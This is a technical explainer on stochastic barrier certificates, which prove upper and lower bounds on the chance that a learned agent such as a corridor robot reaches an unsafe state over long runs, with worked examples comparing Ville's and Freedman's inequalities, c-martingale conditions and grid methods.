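# Barrier certificates for bounding a learned agent's risk of unsafe behaviour over long runs

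## The probability to be bounded and the idea of a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system so that the numbers give a proven upper limit on the probability of the system ever reaching a dangerous state. Control theorists developed the method for systems such as aircraft, heating systems and legged robots, where a designer wants a guarantee in advance and cannot test every course a run might take. The method also applies to an agent that has learned its behaviour, such as a robot controlled by a neural network, if someone can describe, or at least bound, how the agent and its surroundings change from one moment to the next. Long runs are the hard case because an agent that makes thousands of decisions can have a tiny chance of causing harm at each one and still be more likely than not to cause harm before it finishes.

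### A trained agent as a random process

The state of a delivery robot driving down a corridor can be described by three numbers: its distance from the centre line, its heading and its speed. Ten times a second, a trained network called the policy turns the state into a steering command, which is the robot's action. Because the floor is uneven and the wheels slip, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

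Once training has stopped and the policy is fixed, the state determines the action, or the probability of each action, so the action no longer needs to be described separately. The policy and environment together form a closed loop, a single random process that moves from state to state. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) carry out this reduction in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* for a building whose controller switches a heater from room to room. The reduction assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present state. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because if the robot's network has a memory, the memory can be included in the state. Doing so adds more numbers to the state, which increases the computation needed.

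The unsafe set contains the states in which the harm has occurred, which here are those where the robot touches a wall. All other states make up the safe set. The horizon T is the number of decision steps considered. For an hour in the corridor at ten decisions a second, T is 36,000. The same definitions apply to a software agent, whose state describes files and permissions instead of positions.

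The quantity to bound is the probability that the run enters the unsafe set at any step from 0 to T. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, define its complement, the probability of staying safe throughout, and take the worst case over all permitted starting states, so the guarantee holds for each of them. They also explain why T usually has to be finite. Over an infinite run, either the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside, or the probability of staying safe is zero. Gaussian noise added at every step makes that probability zero, because a disturbance large enough to push the system out of the safe set eventually occurs.

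### Neither a one-step risk nor an average cost

The probability of being in the unsafe set at a particular step can be much smaller than the probability of entering it at some point during the run. Laurenti and Lahijanian have a test case that amounts to the corridor robot with its steering switched off. It starts within 0.25 of the centre, between walls at −1 and 1, and drifts sideways by a random amount each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1. From the worst start, the true probability of staying off the walls for ten steps is 0.9884, so the risk is about 1.2%. If the walls did not stop the robot, the probability of being past a wall line at exactly step ten would be about 0.9%. The difference comes from runs that crossed a line earlier and drifted back, which still count as collisions. It hardly matters over ten steps, but over an hour it can be very large, because the risk at any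 single moment may stay small while the risk of at least one collision climbs towards certainty. Several methods for predicting where a random system will be certify only one moment at a time, as *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) points out. Adding up the risks at every moment gives an upper bound for the whole run, but this bound can be far too pessimistic when the run is long.

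The other quantity easily confused with the probability of unsafe behaviour is expected cost, which most training methods minimise. Suppose the cost is the number of steps spent in contact with a wall. A policy that touches the wall for 100 steps in one run out of 1,000 has an expected cost of 0.1. A policy that touches it for a single step in one run out of ten has the same expected cost, but is a hundred times as likely to touch the wall during a run. Abate and colleagues calculate the probability of staying safe by replacing the sum over steps with a product. They score each step 1 if the state is safe and 0 if not, then multiply the scores. The average of this product over runs is the probability that the whole run stays safe.

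### How small risks compound, and why the state matters

If every step carried an independent risk of 0.001, the robot would survive 1,000 steps with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the risk for the run would be about 63%. Over 100 steps the risk would be 9.5%, and over 10,000 steps the robot would survive fewer than one run in 20,000. To hold the risk of a 1,000-step run to 1%, the risk per step would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

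The steps of a real run need not be independent. Suppose we know only that 0.1% of runs fail at each step. The risk of failure over 1,000 steps could then be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same runs fail at every step, to 100%, if no run fails at more than one step.

The state accounts for the difference between these cases. The drifting robot has almost no chance of reaching a wall on the next step when it is in the middle of the corridor, and about a 31% chance when it is at 0.95. An analyst who ignores position must assume the worst case, a risk of nearly one half, at every step. Over ten steps, this gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, when the actual risk is 1.2%.

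*Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Steinhardt and Tedrake, 2011) gives a much starker example. It studies the rimless wheel, a set of spokes without a rim that rolls down a bumpy slope and serves as a simple model of walking. The wheel fails when it stops. A one-step analysis finds the shallowest slope on which the wheel is sure to keep rolling and computes how often the ground is shallower than that. The resulting lower bound on the average number of impacts before failure is 313. The actual average is 643,600, a figure the paper takes from earlier work that solved the problem on a fine grid. The bound is so low because the one-step analysis cannot account for the wheel's speed. At its normal speed, the wheel rolls over a single shallow patch, and only a run of them stops it.

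Examples where extrapolation underestimates the risk are just as easy to construct. A robot that looks safe for its first hundred steps may be moving slowly towards the wall the whole time, and extrapolating from those steps would miss the growing risk of a collision.

### The exact answer, computed backwards

In principle the whole-run risk can be worked out exactly by starting at the end. Write $V_k(x)$ for the probability of being unsafe now or becoming unsafe by step T, given that the run is in state x at step k. This is the value function. At the last step there is nothing left to happen, so $V_T(x)$ is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. At any earlier step $V_k(x)$ is again 1 on the unsafe set, and for a safe state it is the average of the next step's value over the places the system might go:

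$$V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\right]$$

Working back to step 0 gives $V_0(x)$, the risk of the entire run from starting state x.

A simplified corridor shows how the recursion works. The robot is in the centre, near a wall, or touching a wall. At each step, a robot in the centre stays there with probability 0.9 and moves near a wall with probability 0.1. A robot near a wall returns to the centre with probability 0.7, stays near the wall with probability 0.2, and touches it with probability 0.1. We can then compute the recursion one row at a time.

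| Steps remaining | Risk from the centre | Risk from near a wall | Risk in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 1 |

The last entry for the centre, for example, is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.12.

With three zones, the probability can be calculated by hand. A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the recursion requires an average at infinitely many states. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into cells and do the sum cell by cell, with a margin for the error this introduces. This works very well for the drifting robot. Laurenti and Lahijanian use a hundred cells of width 0.02 and prove that the probability of safety is at least 0.975, when the true value is 0.9884. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred cells per variable, six variables require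 a trillion cells. Steinhardt and Tedrake put the practical limit of one such grid method at around five to eight dimensions, whereas a camera image or the internal memory of a neural network has thousands.

Simulation avoids the grid but provides no proof. Prajna (2005) points out in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* that nobody can test all the behaviours of a system with infinitely many states, and that a finite set of simulations may miss the unsafe ones.

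### A level that no run can cross

A barrier certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set, rather than its exact value. The idea is easiest to see in a system without randomness. Prajna looks for a function B of the state with three properties: it is zero or less wherever a run may start, it is positive everywhere in the unsafe set, and it never increases as the system moves. If such a function exists, no run can reach the unsafe set, because B would have to increase from zero or less to a positive value along the way. The states where B equals zero form the barrier between the starting states and the unsafe set.

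Suppose the robot steers perfectly and halves its distance from the centre line at every step. It starts within 0.25 of the line, and the walls are at distance 1. Let B be the distance minus 0.5. B is at most −0.25 at the start and at least 0.5 when the robot touches a wall. Halving the distance never raises B, so the robot never touches a wall, however long the run. Proving this for all runs required checking one inequality per state, about a single step of motion, rather than tracing paths through the corridor.

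The argument also holds under disturbances if they have a fixed maximum size and B does not increase under the worst of them. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so some disturbance, however improbable, will carry the robot across any barrier. A worst-case analysis can then only give the result "unsafe", which is true of nearly every machine and so doesn't help us choose between them.

### An over-estimate of the risk

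For a random system, the certificate B is a nonnegative function that is at least 1 on every unsafe state. The requirement that B never rise is relaxed so that its average over the possible next states may exceed its current value by at most c, the slack. B can still rise sharply on individual steps if the average stays within this limit.

Laurenti and Lahijanian use the value function to explain why this works, as do Chen, Li and Yin (2025) in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*. At the final step, the true risk is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, and B is at least that large everywhere. One step earlier, the true risk in a safe state is the average of the final risks over the possible next states. This cannot exceed the average of B over those states, which is at most the current value of B plus c. So B plus c is an upper bound on the risk with one step to go, and the same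 argument adds another c for each earlier step, back to the start of the run.

In the three-zone corridor, let B be 0 in the centre, 1/9 near a wall and 1 in contact. From the centre, the average next value of B is 0.1 × 1/9 = 1/90, a rise of 1/90 from 0. From near a wall, it is 0.2 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 11/90, also a rise of 1/90, since B starts at 10/90. The slack is therefore 1/90, and the risk over three steps from the centre is at most 3/90, or 3.3%. The true risk, given in the table, is 2.1%. From near a wall, the bound is 14.4% and the true risk is 13.1%. Checking the certificate takes the same two averages for a horizon of any length.

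The bound can be much looser than that. For the drifting robot, Laurenti and Lahijanian report that a fourth-degree polynomial certificate proves a probability of safety of at least 0.8275. This allows a risk of about 17%, while the true risk is about 1.2%. A crude certificate, equal to 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, gives no useful bound, because its expected value can rise by 0.5 in one step from right beside the wall, and the slack has to cover that worst case. The grid works better on this one-dimensional problem. The reason to use certificates is that for some systems nobody can build the grid. Even there, Laurenti and Lahijanian warn that the usual ways of finding and checking a certificate also become exponentially harder as the number of state dimensions grows.

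### Where the method came from

The probabilistic part of the idea predates the term "barrier certificate". Kushner (1966), in *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, bounded the probability that a function of a random system's state exceeds a given level within a given time. He adapted Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities that engineers use to show that a system without noise settles down. In a later survey, *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, Kushner (1974) compared the case where the function's value does not rise on average (a supermartingale) to a gambler's fortunes in an unfair game, and stressed that a calculation about one step gives a bound on the whole path. His work gave no general method for finding the function.

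*Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2004) showed that for systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for the certificate and its bound by convex optimisation, a class of problem that software solves reliably. The paper required that the certificate never rise on average. As Steinhardt and Tedrake observed, this requirement rules out most systems whose noise persists even at the point where they are supposed to rest.

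Steinhardt and Tedrake (usually cited as 2012) returned to Kushner's finite horizon, let the certificate rise slightly on average at each step, and kept the computer search. In one test, a pendulum had to stay balanced upright for an hour, or 360,000 steps, under constant random jolts. They proved that the failure probability was below one in 1,000 for a fairly large region of starting positions, and estimated that the true probability was as low as about one in ten billion. The gap did not trouble them much, because a robot's designer mostly wants to know from which states the machine will succeed 99% of the time, and the region they could certify was not much smaller than the true region.

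## Choosing a per-step condition and deriving the bound for the whole run

Every certificate B for a random system is non-negative, at least 1 on the unsafe set, and at most b0 wherever a run may start. The remaining requirement limits how much B may rise on average in one step, and designers choose how strict this limit is. A strict limit gives a strong bound, but many systems cannot meet it. Loosening the limit lets more systems qualify, but the bound then gets worse as the run gets longer.

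### No rise on average

Under the strictest condition, the expected next value of B from any safe state is at most its current value. The values of B along a run then form a supermartingale, and the risk is at most b0 however long the run lasts.

This result is Ville's inequality, and Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give a short proof in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. In gambling terms, B is the fortune of Kushner's gambler, who stops playing as soon as it reaches 1. Stopping early cannot make an unfair game favourable, so the average final fortune is at most b0. Unsafe runs end with at least 1 and all other runs with at least 0, so if a fraction p of runs become unsafe, the average is at least p. Therefore, p is at most b0. The argument fails if B can be negative, because large losses on the safe runs could then offset the unsafe ones in the average.

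A test system from Chen and colleagues is a favourable case for the condition. Each step multiplies the state, a single number x, by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. The system starts at −0.9 and is safe while x stays between −1 and 1. Take B = x⁴. The fourth power of the multiplier averages 0.7625, so B falls by about 24% on average at every step, and the risk of ever leaving the safe range is at most 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The bound is loose, since the exact risk over 50 steps is 0.2321, but computing the bound takes only one integral.

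The condition works here because the noise shrinks with x. The drifting corridor robot's noise never shrinks, so the robot is certain to hit a wall eventually, and no certificate of this kind can have a b0 below 1. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for any system with a bounded safe set and Gaussian noise added at each step. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) traces the continuous-time version of the condition back to Kushner.

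If the run ends when the robot reaches a goal, the probability of arriving safely can be well above zero, because some runs will get there before noise pushes the robot into a wall. B then only has to avoid rising on average in safe states outside the goal. Cao and colleagues cite a theorem that if every run is sure to arrive or fail eventually, and the true probability of success meets the required level, then some function satisfies this weaker condition and proves that the level is met.

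Sometimes part of what happens next is unknown rather than random. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, use the example of a water tank, where rainfall is random but monthly demand can take any value in a fixed range. They require that B not rise on average for any demand in that range. With a concave B and convexity assumptions on the system, they recover the same all-time bound.

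### A fixed rise at each step

If the noise never dies down, the designer can fall back on the slack c introduced earlier and give up the guarantee for all time. This is the c-martingale condition, and its bound is

$$\text{risk within } T \text{ steps} \le b_0 + cT$$

The backward argument in the three-zone corridor already gave this result, but Ville's inequality gives it too. Add to B the slack that the run has not yet used:

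$$W_k = B(x_k) + c\,(T-k)$$

At each step, B rises by at most c on average and the unused slack falls by exactly c, so their sum W does not rise on average. W is non-negative up to step T, starts at no more than b0 + cT, and is at least 1 whenever the run is unsafe. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the run becomes unsafe by step T is therefore at most b0 + cT.

In *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) apply this bound to more complicated instructions, such as "if you start in region 0, stay out of region 1 for the whole run or stay out of region 2 for the whole run". They list the ways of breaking an instruction, split each into a series of moves from one region to another, and find certificates for the moves. The c-martingale condition suits this method because it does not require the system to settle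 down.

The bound adds the full slack c at every step, whatever state the run is in. It therefore adds as much for a robot that stays at the position where B rises fastest as for one that passes through that position once in a thousand steps.

### Counting the pull back towards safety

A steered robot that has strayed from the centre usually moves back. To take account of this, the condition can let the permitted next value depend on the present one:

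$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\right] \le \frac{B(x)}{\alpha} + \beta$$

Here α is at least 1 and β is between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives the c-martingale condition with β as the slack. With a larger α, B must shrink in proportion to its size before the fixed amount β is added.

The bound depends on what the condition permits at the brink, where B equals 1 and the expected next value may be up to 1/α + β. Chen and colleagues give the two cases, which they separate by the sign of γ = αβ − α + 1. If 1/α + β is less than 1, so that γ is negative, then

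$$\text{risk} \le 1-(1-b_0)(1-\beta)^T$$

If 1/α + β is 1 or more, then

$$\text{risk} \le \frac{b_0}{\alpha^T} + \beta\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}+\dots+\frac{1}{\alpha^{T-1}}\right)$$

The first formula also follows from Ville's inequality. When 1/α is below 1 − β, the condition implies that the gap between B and 1 shrinks on average by a factor of no less than 1 − β per step. Consider

$$U_k = 1-\left(1-B(x_k)\right)(1-\beta)^{T-k}$$

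This quantity is non-negative, does not rise on average, and is at least 1 whenever B is. Its starting value is the bound.

The formula has the same form as the one for compounding independent risks, with β as the risk per step. It cannot be improved without more information about the system, at least for runs that start at B = 0. For example, suppose that B starts at 0 and, at each step, jumps to 1 with probability β or otherwise stays at 0. This system meets the condition for any α, and its risk is exactly 1 − (1 − β)^T.

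Any constant β above 0 therefore makes the bound uninformative for long enough runs. In the first formula, (1 − β)^T goes to 0 as T grows, so the bound goes to 1. In the second, with α above 1, the bound tends to αβ/(α − 1), which is at least 1 because that case requires αβ to be at least α − 1. With α = 1, the sum is βT, which grows without limit.

For a horizon of 100 steps, with b0 = 0.05 and a slack of 0.001 per step, the fixed rise gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The condition with α and β gives about 0.14, provided α is a little above 1.001 so that the first formula applies. A supermartingale with the same b0 would give 0.05, but the comparison is hardly fair because a system that needs no slack is usually a different, better-behaved one.

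An improvement of one hundredth is small, but the difference grows with the bound, as the three-zone corridor shows. Its earlier certificate had a slack of 1/90. For the new condition, we set B to 0 in the centre, 0.1125 near a wall and 1 in contact, with β = 0.01125 and 1/α = 1 − β. The average from each safe zone then meets the limit exactly.

| Steps, starting from the centre | True risk | Bound with a fixed rise | Bound with α and β |
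|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 19.2% | 22.2% | 20.3% |
| 100 | 67.3% | 111% (vacuous) | 67.7% |

The new bound stays close to the true risk because β here equals the long-run rate at which robots that have not yet touched a wall go on to touch one. An exact match is possible with three states and free choice of B, but unlikely for a real robot.

Santoyo and colleagues study the continuous-time version, which they credit to Kushner. Their bounds have the same structure, with e^(−βT) in place of (1 − β)^T. They report that the state-dependent condition is never worse than the fixed rise and is often better when noise is high.

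### The function can matter more than the condition

For example, a corridor robot halves its distance from the centre line at every step but also receives a Gaussian sideways push with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it starts within 0.25 of the line and the walls are at distance 1, its chance of touching a wall in 100 steps is far below one in a trillion.

With B = x², the expected next value is x²/4 + 0.01. The fixed-rise bound over 100 steps is 0.0625 + 1, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. The condition with α and β gives 66%, which is an improvement but still useless for deciding whether to run the robot. The strong pull towards the centre (α = 4) does not lower this bound further, because α does not appear in the first formula.

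With B = x⁴, the largest average rise falls to about 0.00036 and b0 falls to 0.004. The fixed rise now gives a bound of 4.0%, and the condition with α and β gives 3.9%. Changing the function therefore brought the bound down from vacuous to 4%, while changing the condition after that lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. The fourth power gives a tighter bound because it is much flatter near the centre, where the robot spends nearly all its time, so noise there adds less to the bound.

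### Working backwards, and a constraint that can go

Chen and colleagues prove the bounds by comparing B with the value function. Their claim is that with n steps to go,

$$V_{T-n}(x) \le \frac{B(x)}{\alpha^n} + \beta\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}+\dots+\frac{1}{\alpha^{n-1}}\right)$$

For safe states, the proof is the same backward argument as the earlier one for a fixed slack c, except that each further step back divides the B term by α and adds β/α^n instead of c.

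Unsafe states need a separate argument. The exact risk there is 1 at every step, so the over-estimate must never drop below 1. With α = 1 it never does, because each backward step only adds slack. With α above 1, each backward step divides B by α, so the estimate can fall below 1. The usual remedy is to require 1/α + β ≥ 1, or equivalently γ ≥ 0, which keeps the estimate at 1 or above even on an unsafe state where B is exactly 1.

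Chen and colleagues noticed that this is more than the proof needs. If B is well above 1 on the unsafe set, it can shrink for a while and still be at least 1 at the end. They drop the requirement on γ and ask directly that the estimate be at least 1 on every unsafe state. This looks like a separate inequality for each step of the run. At any given state, however, the estimate either rises all the way back through the run or falls all the way, so it is enough to check the two ends. One end is the familiar requirement that B be at least 1, which leaves a single new inequality:

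$$\frac{B(x)}{\alpha^T} + \beta\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}+\dots+\frac{1}{\alpha^{T-1}}\right) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every unsafe } x$$

With this in place, α can be any positive number and β can even be negative.

They tested both versions over 50 steps on the system that multiplies x by a random number, and used a computer to find the best polynomial of degree six for each value of α. The exact risk is 0.2321.

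| α | Bound, with γ at least 0 | Bound, with the new inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5903 | 0.5896 |
| 1.002 | 0.6225 | 0.5891 |
| 1.006 | 0.6881 | 0.5900 |
| 1.01 | 0.7428 | 0.5915 |

The older bound gets worse as α grows because the constraint requires β to be at least 1 − 1/α. At α = 1.01, this means a slack of about 0.0099 at each of 50 steps, even though the system needs none. The values of γ that Chen and colleagues report for α above 1 imply that their new certificates have β close to zero. These certificates are in effect rescaled supermartingales, so it makes sense that the bound hardly depends on α.

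The gain is smaller than it appears in the last row, because a user who tried several values of α would get 0.5903 from the old condition and 0.5891 from the new one. In practice, the new condition makes a poor guess at α less harmful, which is useful because the user must fix α before the search starts.

Neither version comes near 0.2321, probably because the polynomial is not flexible enough. The chance of leaving on the next step is 25% just inside the edge of the safe set, while the risk just outside is 1 by definition. A polynomial of degree six cannot change that sharply, so it has to be too high inside the set. A related experiment on the same system supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues reverse the argument to get a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target region, here the values of x between −0.6 and 0.6, without first leaving the safe set. The exact probability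 is 0.7708, and their bound rises from 0.2027 with degree two to 0.3995 with degree six and 0.6080 with degree fourteen.

In Chen and colleagues' second test, the drifting robot starts within 0.1 of the centre and runs for 20 steps. The new inequality does not improve the bound. The best bound is 0.19, at α = 0.96, where the condition lets B grow in proportion to its size. A 2024 variant that allows α below 1 gives the same figure, and letting B rise by a fixed amount at each step gives 0.21. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new inequality doesn't help because the bounds are already quite tight. They seem looser than that, since a standard approximation for random walks puts the true risk from the worst start at about 4%, well below the bounds obtained with degree-four polynomials.

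### A separate certificate for each step

All the conditions so far use one function for the entire run. The exact risk does depend on how much time is left, and a robot near a wall is in less danger with one step to go than with a thousand. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, therefore use a different function $B_i$ for each number i of steps remaining. They require

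$$\mathbb{E}\left[B_{i-1}(x') \mid x\right] \le B_i(x) + \beta_i$$

where x′ is the next state and each step has its own slack. The risk is at most b0 plus the sum of the slacks, and the proof is the same backward induction as before.

Their main interest is in obstacles that move. A single function can handle these if every obstacle's position is added to the state, but the extra dimensions soon make the search intractable. Using a separate function for each step lets the unsafe set change between steps without enlarging the state.

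Under this condition, the bound can in principle equal the true risk. It does so when each $B_i$ is the exact risk with $i$ steps to go, which makes every slack zero. The table of exact risks for the three-zone corridor is such a certificate. However, a run of 36,000 steps needs 36,000 functions.

Most of the conditions in use are sufficient but not necessary, as *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) notes, so a failed search for a certificate does not show that the system is dangerous. That paper proves a converse for runs of unlimited length that must reach a target. Under suitable assumptions, a certificate exists if the system succeeds with the required probability from every state in a closed and bounded starting set. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026)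 proves a converse for finite horizons in continuous time. If the noise acts in every direction and the safe set has a regular boundary, a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system strictly exceeds the required safety level. The polynomial may still be too large to find, and the paper leaves scalable search to future work.

### Using the size of the surprises

Ville's inequality uses only the average change in B, so it does not distinguish a robot that drifts a millimetre at a time from one that usually stays still but occasionally leaps across the corridor, if the average is the same for both. Engineers often also know how widely each step can vary. Cosner and colleagues use this knowledge through Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for supermartingales from the 1970s that takes this variation into account.

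They describe safety with a function h that measures the remaining margin, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The run is unsafe once h is negative. The c-martingale condition then says that h may fall by at most c on average per step. To use Ville's inequality, one needs an upper limit H on h, because the certificate is B = 1 − h/H and would otherwise become negative. The bound is

$$\text{risk} \le 1-\frac{h_0-cT}{H}$$

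where h0 is the margin at the start. The limit H is awkward. If the same robot, at the same distance from the same obstacle, moves to a hall ten times as wide, the bound gets much worse although the danger has not changed. For the distance to an obstacle on an open floor, which is the margin in their walking-robot simulation, there is no H at all.

Freedman's inequality does without H but makes two other demands. Call the amount by which h falls short of its predicted average the surprise. No surprise may exceed a fixed size d, and the variance of the next value of h, given the present state, may not exceed σ². Write ℓ = (h0 − cT)/d for the margin left after subtracting all the slack, measured in units of the largest surprise, and v = σ²T/d² for the total variance in the same units. Then

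$$\text{risk} \le \left(\frac{v}{\ell+v}\right)^{\ell+v} e^{\ell}$$

Suppose h is at most 10, 8 remains after subtracting the slack for the whole run, no surprise exceeds 1, and σ is 0.1 over 100 steps. Ville's inequality gives a bound of 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. In Freedman's inequality, ℓ is 8 and v is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the bound is (1/9)⁹ × e⁸, or about 0.000008. Freedman's bound is far smaller because random variations of 0.1 per step add up to a standard deviation of only 1 over 100 steps, and the run would have to lose eight times that to become unsafe.

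Freedman's bound soon loses its advantage over Ville's as the variance grows. With everything else unchanged, it is 0.06 at σ = 0.3, 0.18 at σ = 0.4 and 0.31 at σ = 0.5, while Ville's stays at 0.2. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as good as Ville's whenever σ²T is at most d times the remaining margin and that margin is below H by at least about 2.6d. The worked case fails the second condition, because its margin of 8 is above the limit of about 7.4, yet Freedman's bound is some 26,000 times smaller than Ville's there. The conditions exclude many cases where Freedman's bound would help.

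The proof turns out to be Ville's inequality again, applied to an exponential. Let S be the running total of the surprises, in units of d, and let Q be the variance accumulated so far in the same units. For any positive θ, the quantity

$$\exp\left(\theta S-(e^{\theta}-1-\theta)\,Q\right)$$

starts at 1 and does not rise on average, as long as no single surprise exceeds 1. A run can become unsafe only if S reaches ℓ, and at that moment the exponential is at least exp(θℓ − (e^θ − 1 − θ)v). Ville's inequality says that the chance of this is at most one divided by that number. The best choice of θ is the logarithm of 1 + ℓ/v, which gives the formula above. Just as x⁴ did better than x² for the steered robot, an exponential does better than a straight line when large losses have to build up from many small ones.

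The bound holds only if d is at least the largest surprise possible in a single step. Gaussian noise has no largest surprise, so the inequality does not apply to it directly, and an engineer who truncates the noise must account for the part cut off. For a learned policy, the danger is a rare event that the model of the system leaves out. If a single step can reduce the robot's margin by 8 units, a calculation with d = 1 is wrong. As long as the noise stays within the stated limits on d and σ, its shape does not matter and may change during the run.

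Cosner and colleagues tested the bound on a one-dimensional system that keeps 99% of its value at each step and receives a random push of at most 1. They used three differently shaped noise distributions and runs of up to 400 steps. The bound held for all three, though it was well above the failure rates in 1,000 simulated runs. A worst-case analysis of the same system guarantees only that the value never settles below −100. The value would get close to −100 only if the largest possible push in the wrong direction came again and again.

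### Proving that the risk is at least so much

A 20% bound on the risk of unsafe behaviour could mean that the robot is dangerous or that the certificate is loose. Simulation can estimate the actual risk. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) show in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* how to prove an upper limit on the probability of staying safe, which gives a lower limit on the risk.

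Reversing the inequalities in the backward argument of Chen and colleagues gives a lower bound on the risk. In the simplest version, the function v is at most 0 on safe states and at most 1 on unsafe states, and from every safe state it must rise on average by at least β per step. If v + βT is also at most 1 on unsafe states, then the risk over T steps from a starting state x is at least v(x) + βT. The general version multiplies v by a constant at each step, much as before.

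For the three-zone corridor over 20 steps, let v be −0.1 in the centre, 0 near a wall and 0.8 in contact, with β = 0.01. The average next value is −0.09 from the centre and −0.07 + 0.08 = 0.01 from near a wall, a rise of 0.01 in both cases. The risk from the centre is therefore at least −0.1 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.1, or 10%. The true risk of 19.2% lies between this proven lower bound and the proven upper bound of 20.3% found earlier.

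Earlier conditions of this kind required the function to have an upper limit over every state the system could reach in one step. If those states extend to infinity, no polynomial except a constant qualifies, and Xue and colleagues show that constants prove nothing useful. Their condition drops this requirement. In one test, a number starts at −0.9, moves by up to 1 in either direction at each step, and is safe while it is not above 0. The simulated probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.4794, and they prove that the true probability is at most 0.5141. This bound took a polynomial of degree 14. With the same settings, degree 8 gave 0.9990, barely below the trivial bound of 1.

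Their other discrete-time test is a model of predator and prey populations over 50 steps. The probability of safety, estimated from a million simulated runs, is 0.8141. The new condition proves that it is at most 0.8202, while the older condition, with polynomials of the same degree, proves only that it is at most 0.9445. The new bound rules out any valid certificate of 90% safety for this system, so an engineer who needed that level could stop looking for one and change the system instead.

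## Working out how allowed increases add up over a long run

Under the c-martingale condition, the bound on the risk of a run is b0 + cT. Anyone who sets a limit ε on that risk therefore also sets a limit on the slack:

$$c \le \frac{\varepsilon - b_0}{T}$$

For a risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, the slack can be at most 0.00001 per step if the starting value b0 is zero, and at most 0.000005 if b0 is 0.5%. The corridor robot's hour of 36,000 steps allows at most about 0.00000028 per step. Scaling B down does not help, because B has to be at least 1 in the unsafe set. Slack this small also requires an accurate model, since an error of 0.00001 in the predicted average of B would use up all the slack allowed at each step of a 1,000-step run.

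The same formula gives the horizon at which the bound becomes vacuous, T = (1 − b0)/c. The average number of steps before the run becomes unsafe is at least this large, because B has to climb from at most b0 to at least 1 and climbs by at most c per step on average. This minimum can be close to the true average or far below it, as two versions of the corridor robot show.

### When errors stay

The drifting robot receives a random sideways push at each step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and never corrects its course. It starts within 0.25 of the centre, and the walls are at −1 and 1. The barrier function is B = x², where x is the robot's sideways position. A push w changes x² to x² + 2xw + w². The middle term averages 0 and the last averages 0.01, so B rises by 0.01 on average wherever the robot is in the corridor. B starts at no more than 0.25², or 0.0625.

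| Steps | True risk from the worst start | Bound from B = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 16% |
| 50 | about 32% | 56% |
| 94 | about 58% | 100% (vacuous) |

The true risks for 50 and 94 steps are estimates that treat the robot's path as continuous diffusion, with a correction for the gaps between steps. At ten steps the bound is about 14 times the true risk. At 50 steps it is less than twice the true risk, and by the time the bound becomes vacuous, the robot has more likely than not hit a wall. The average time to a collision is about 106 steps, and the certificate guarantees an average of at least 93.75.

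The small increases add up here because each push moves the robot to a new position and nothing moves it back. The 0.01 that the certificate allows for each step therefore corresponds to a real and lasting loss of safety. This robot isn't safe for an hour, so no certificate could prove that it is, although a better one could improve the figure for ten steps.

### Certificates and grids on the same robot

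Laurenti and Lahijanian ran several methods on the drifting robot over ten steps. The table adds the hand-made certificate x² to their results.

| Method | Proven probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Polynomial certificate, degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural-network certificate, two layers of 32 units | 0.802 |
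| B = x², by hand | 0.8375 |
| Grid with cells of width 0.1 | 0.751 |
| Grid with cells of width 0.02 | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The hand-made certificate is a polynomial of degree two and proves 0.8375, while the computer search at that degree proved only 0.001. It also beats the search at degree four, which could have returned x². The search's results at both degrees must therefore reflect its settings, since polynomials of those degrees can do better.

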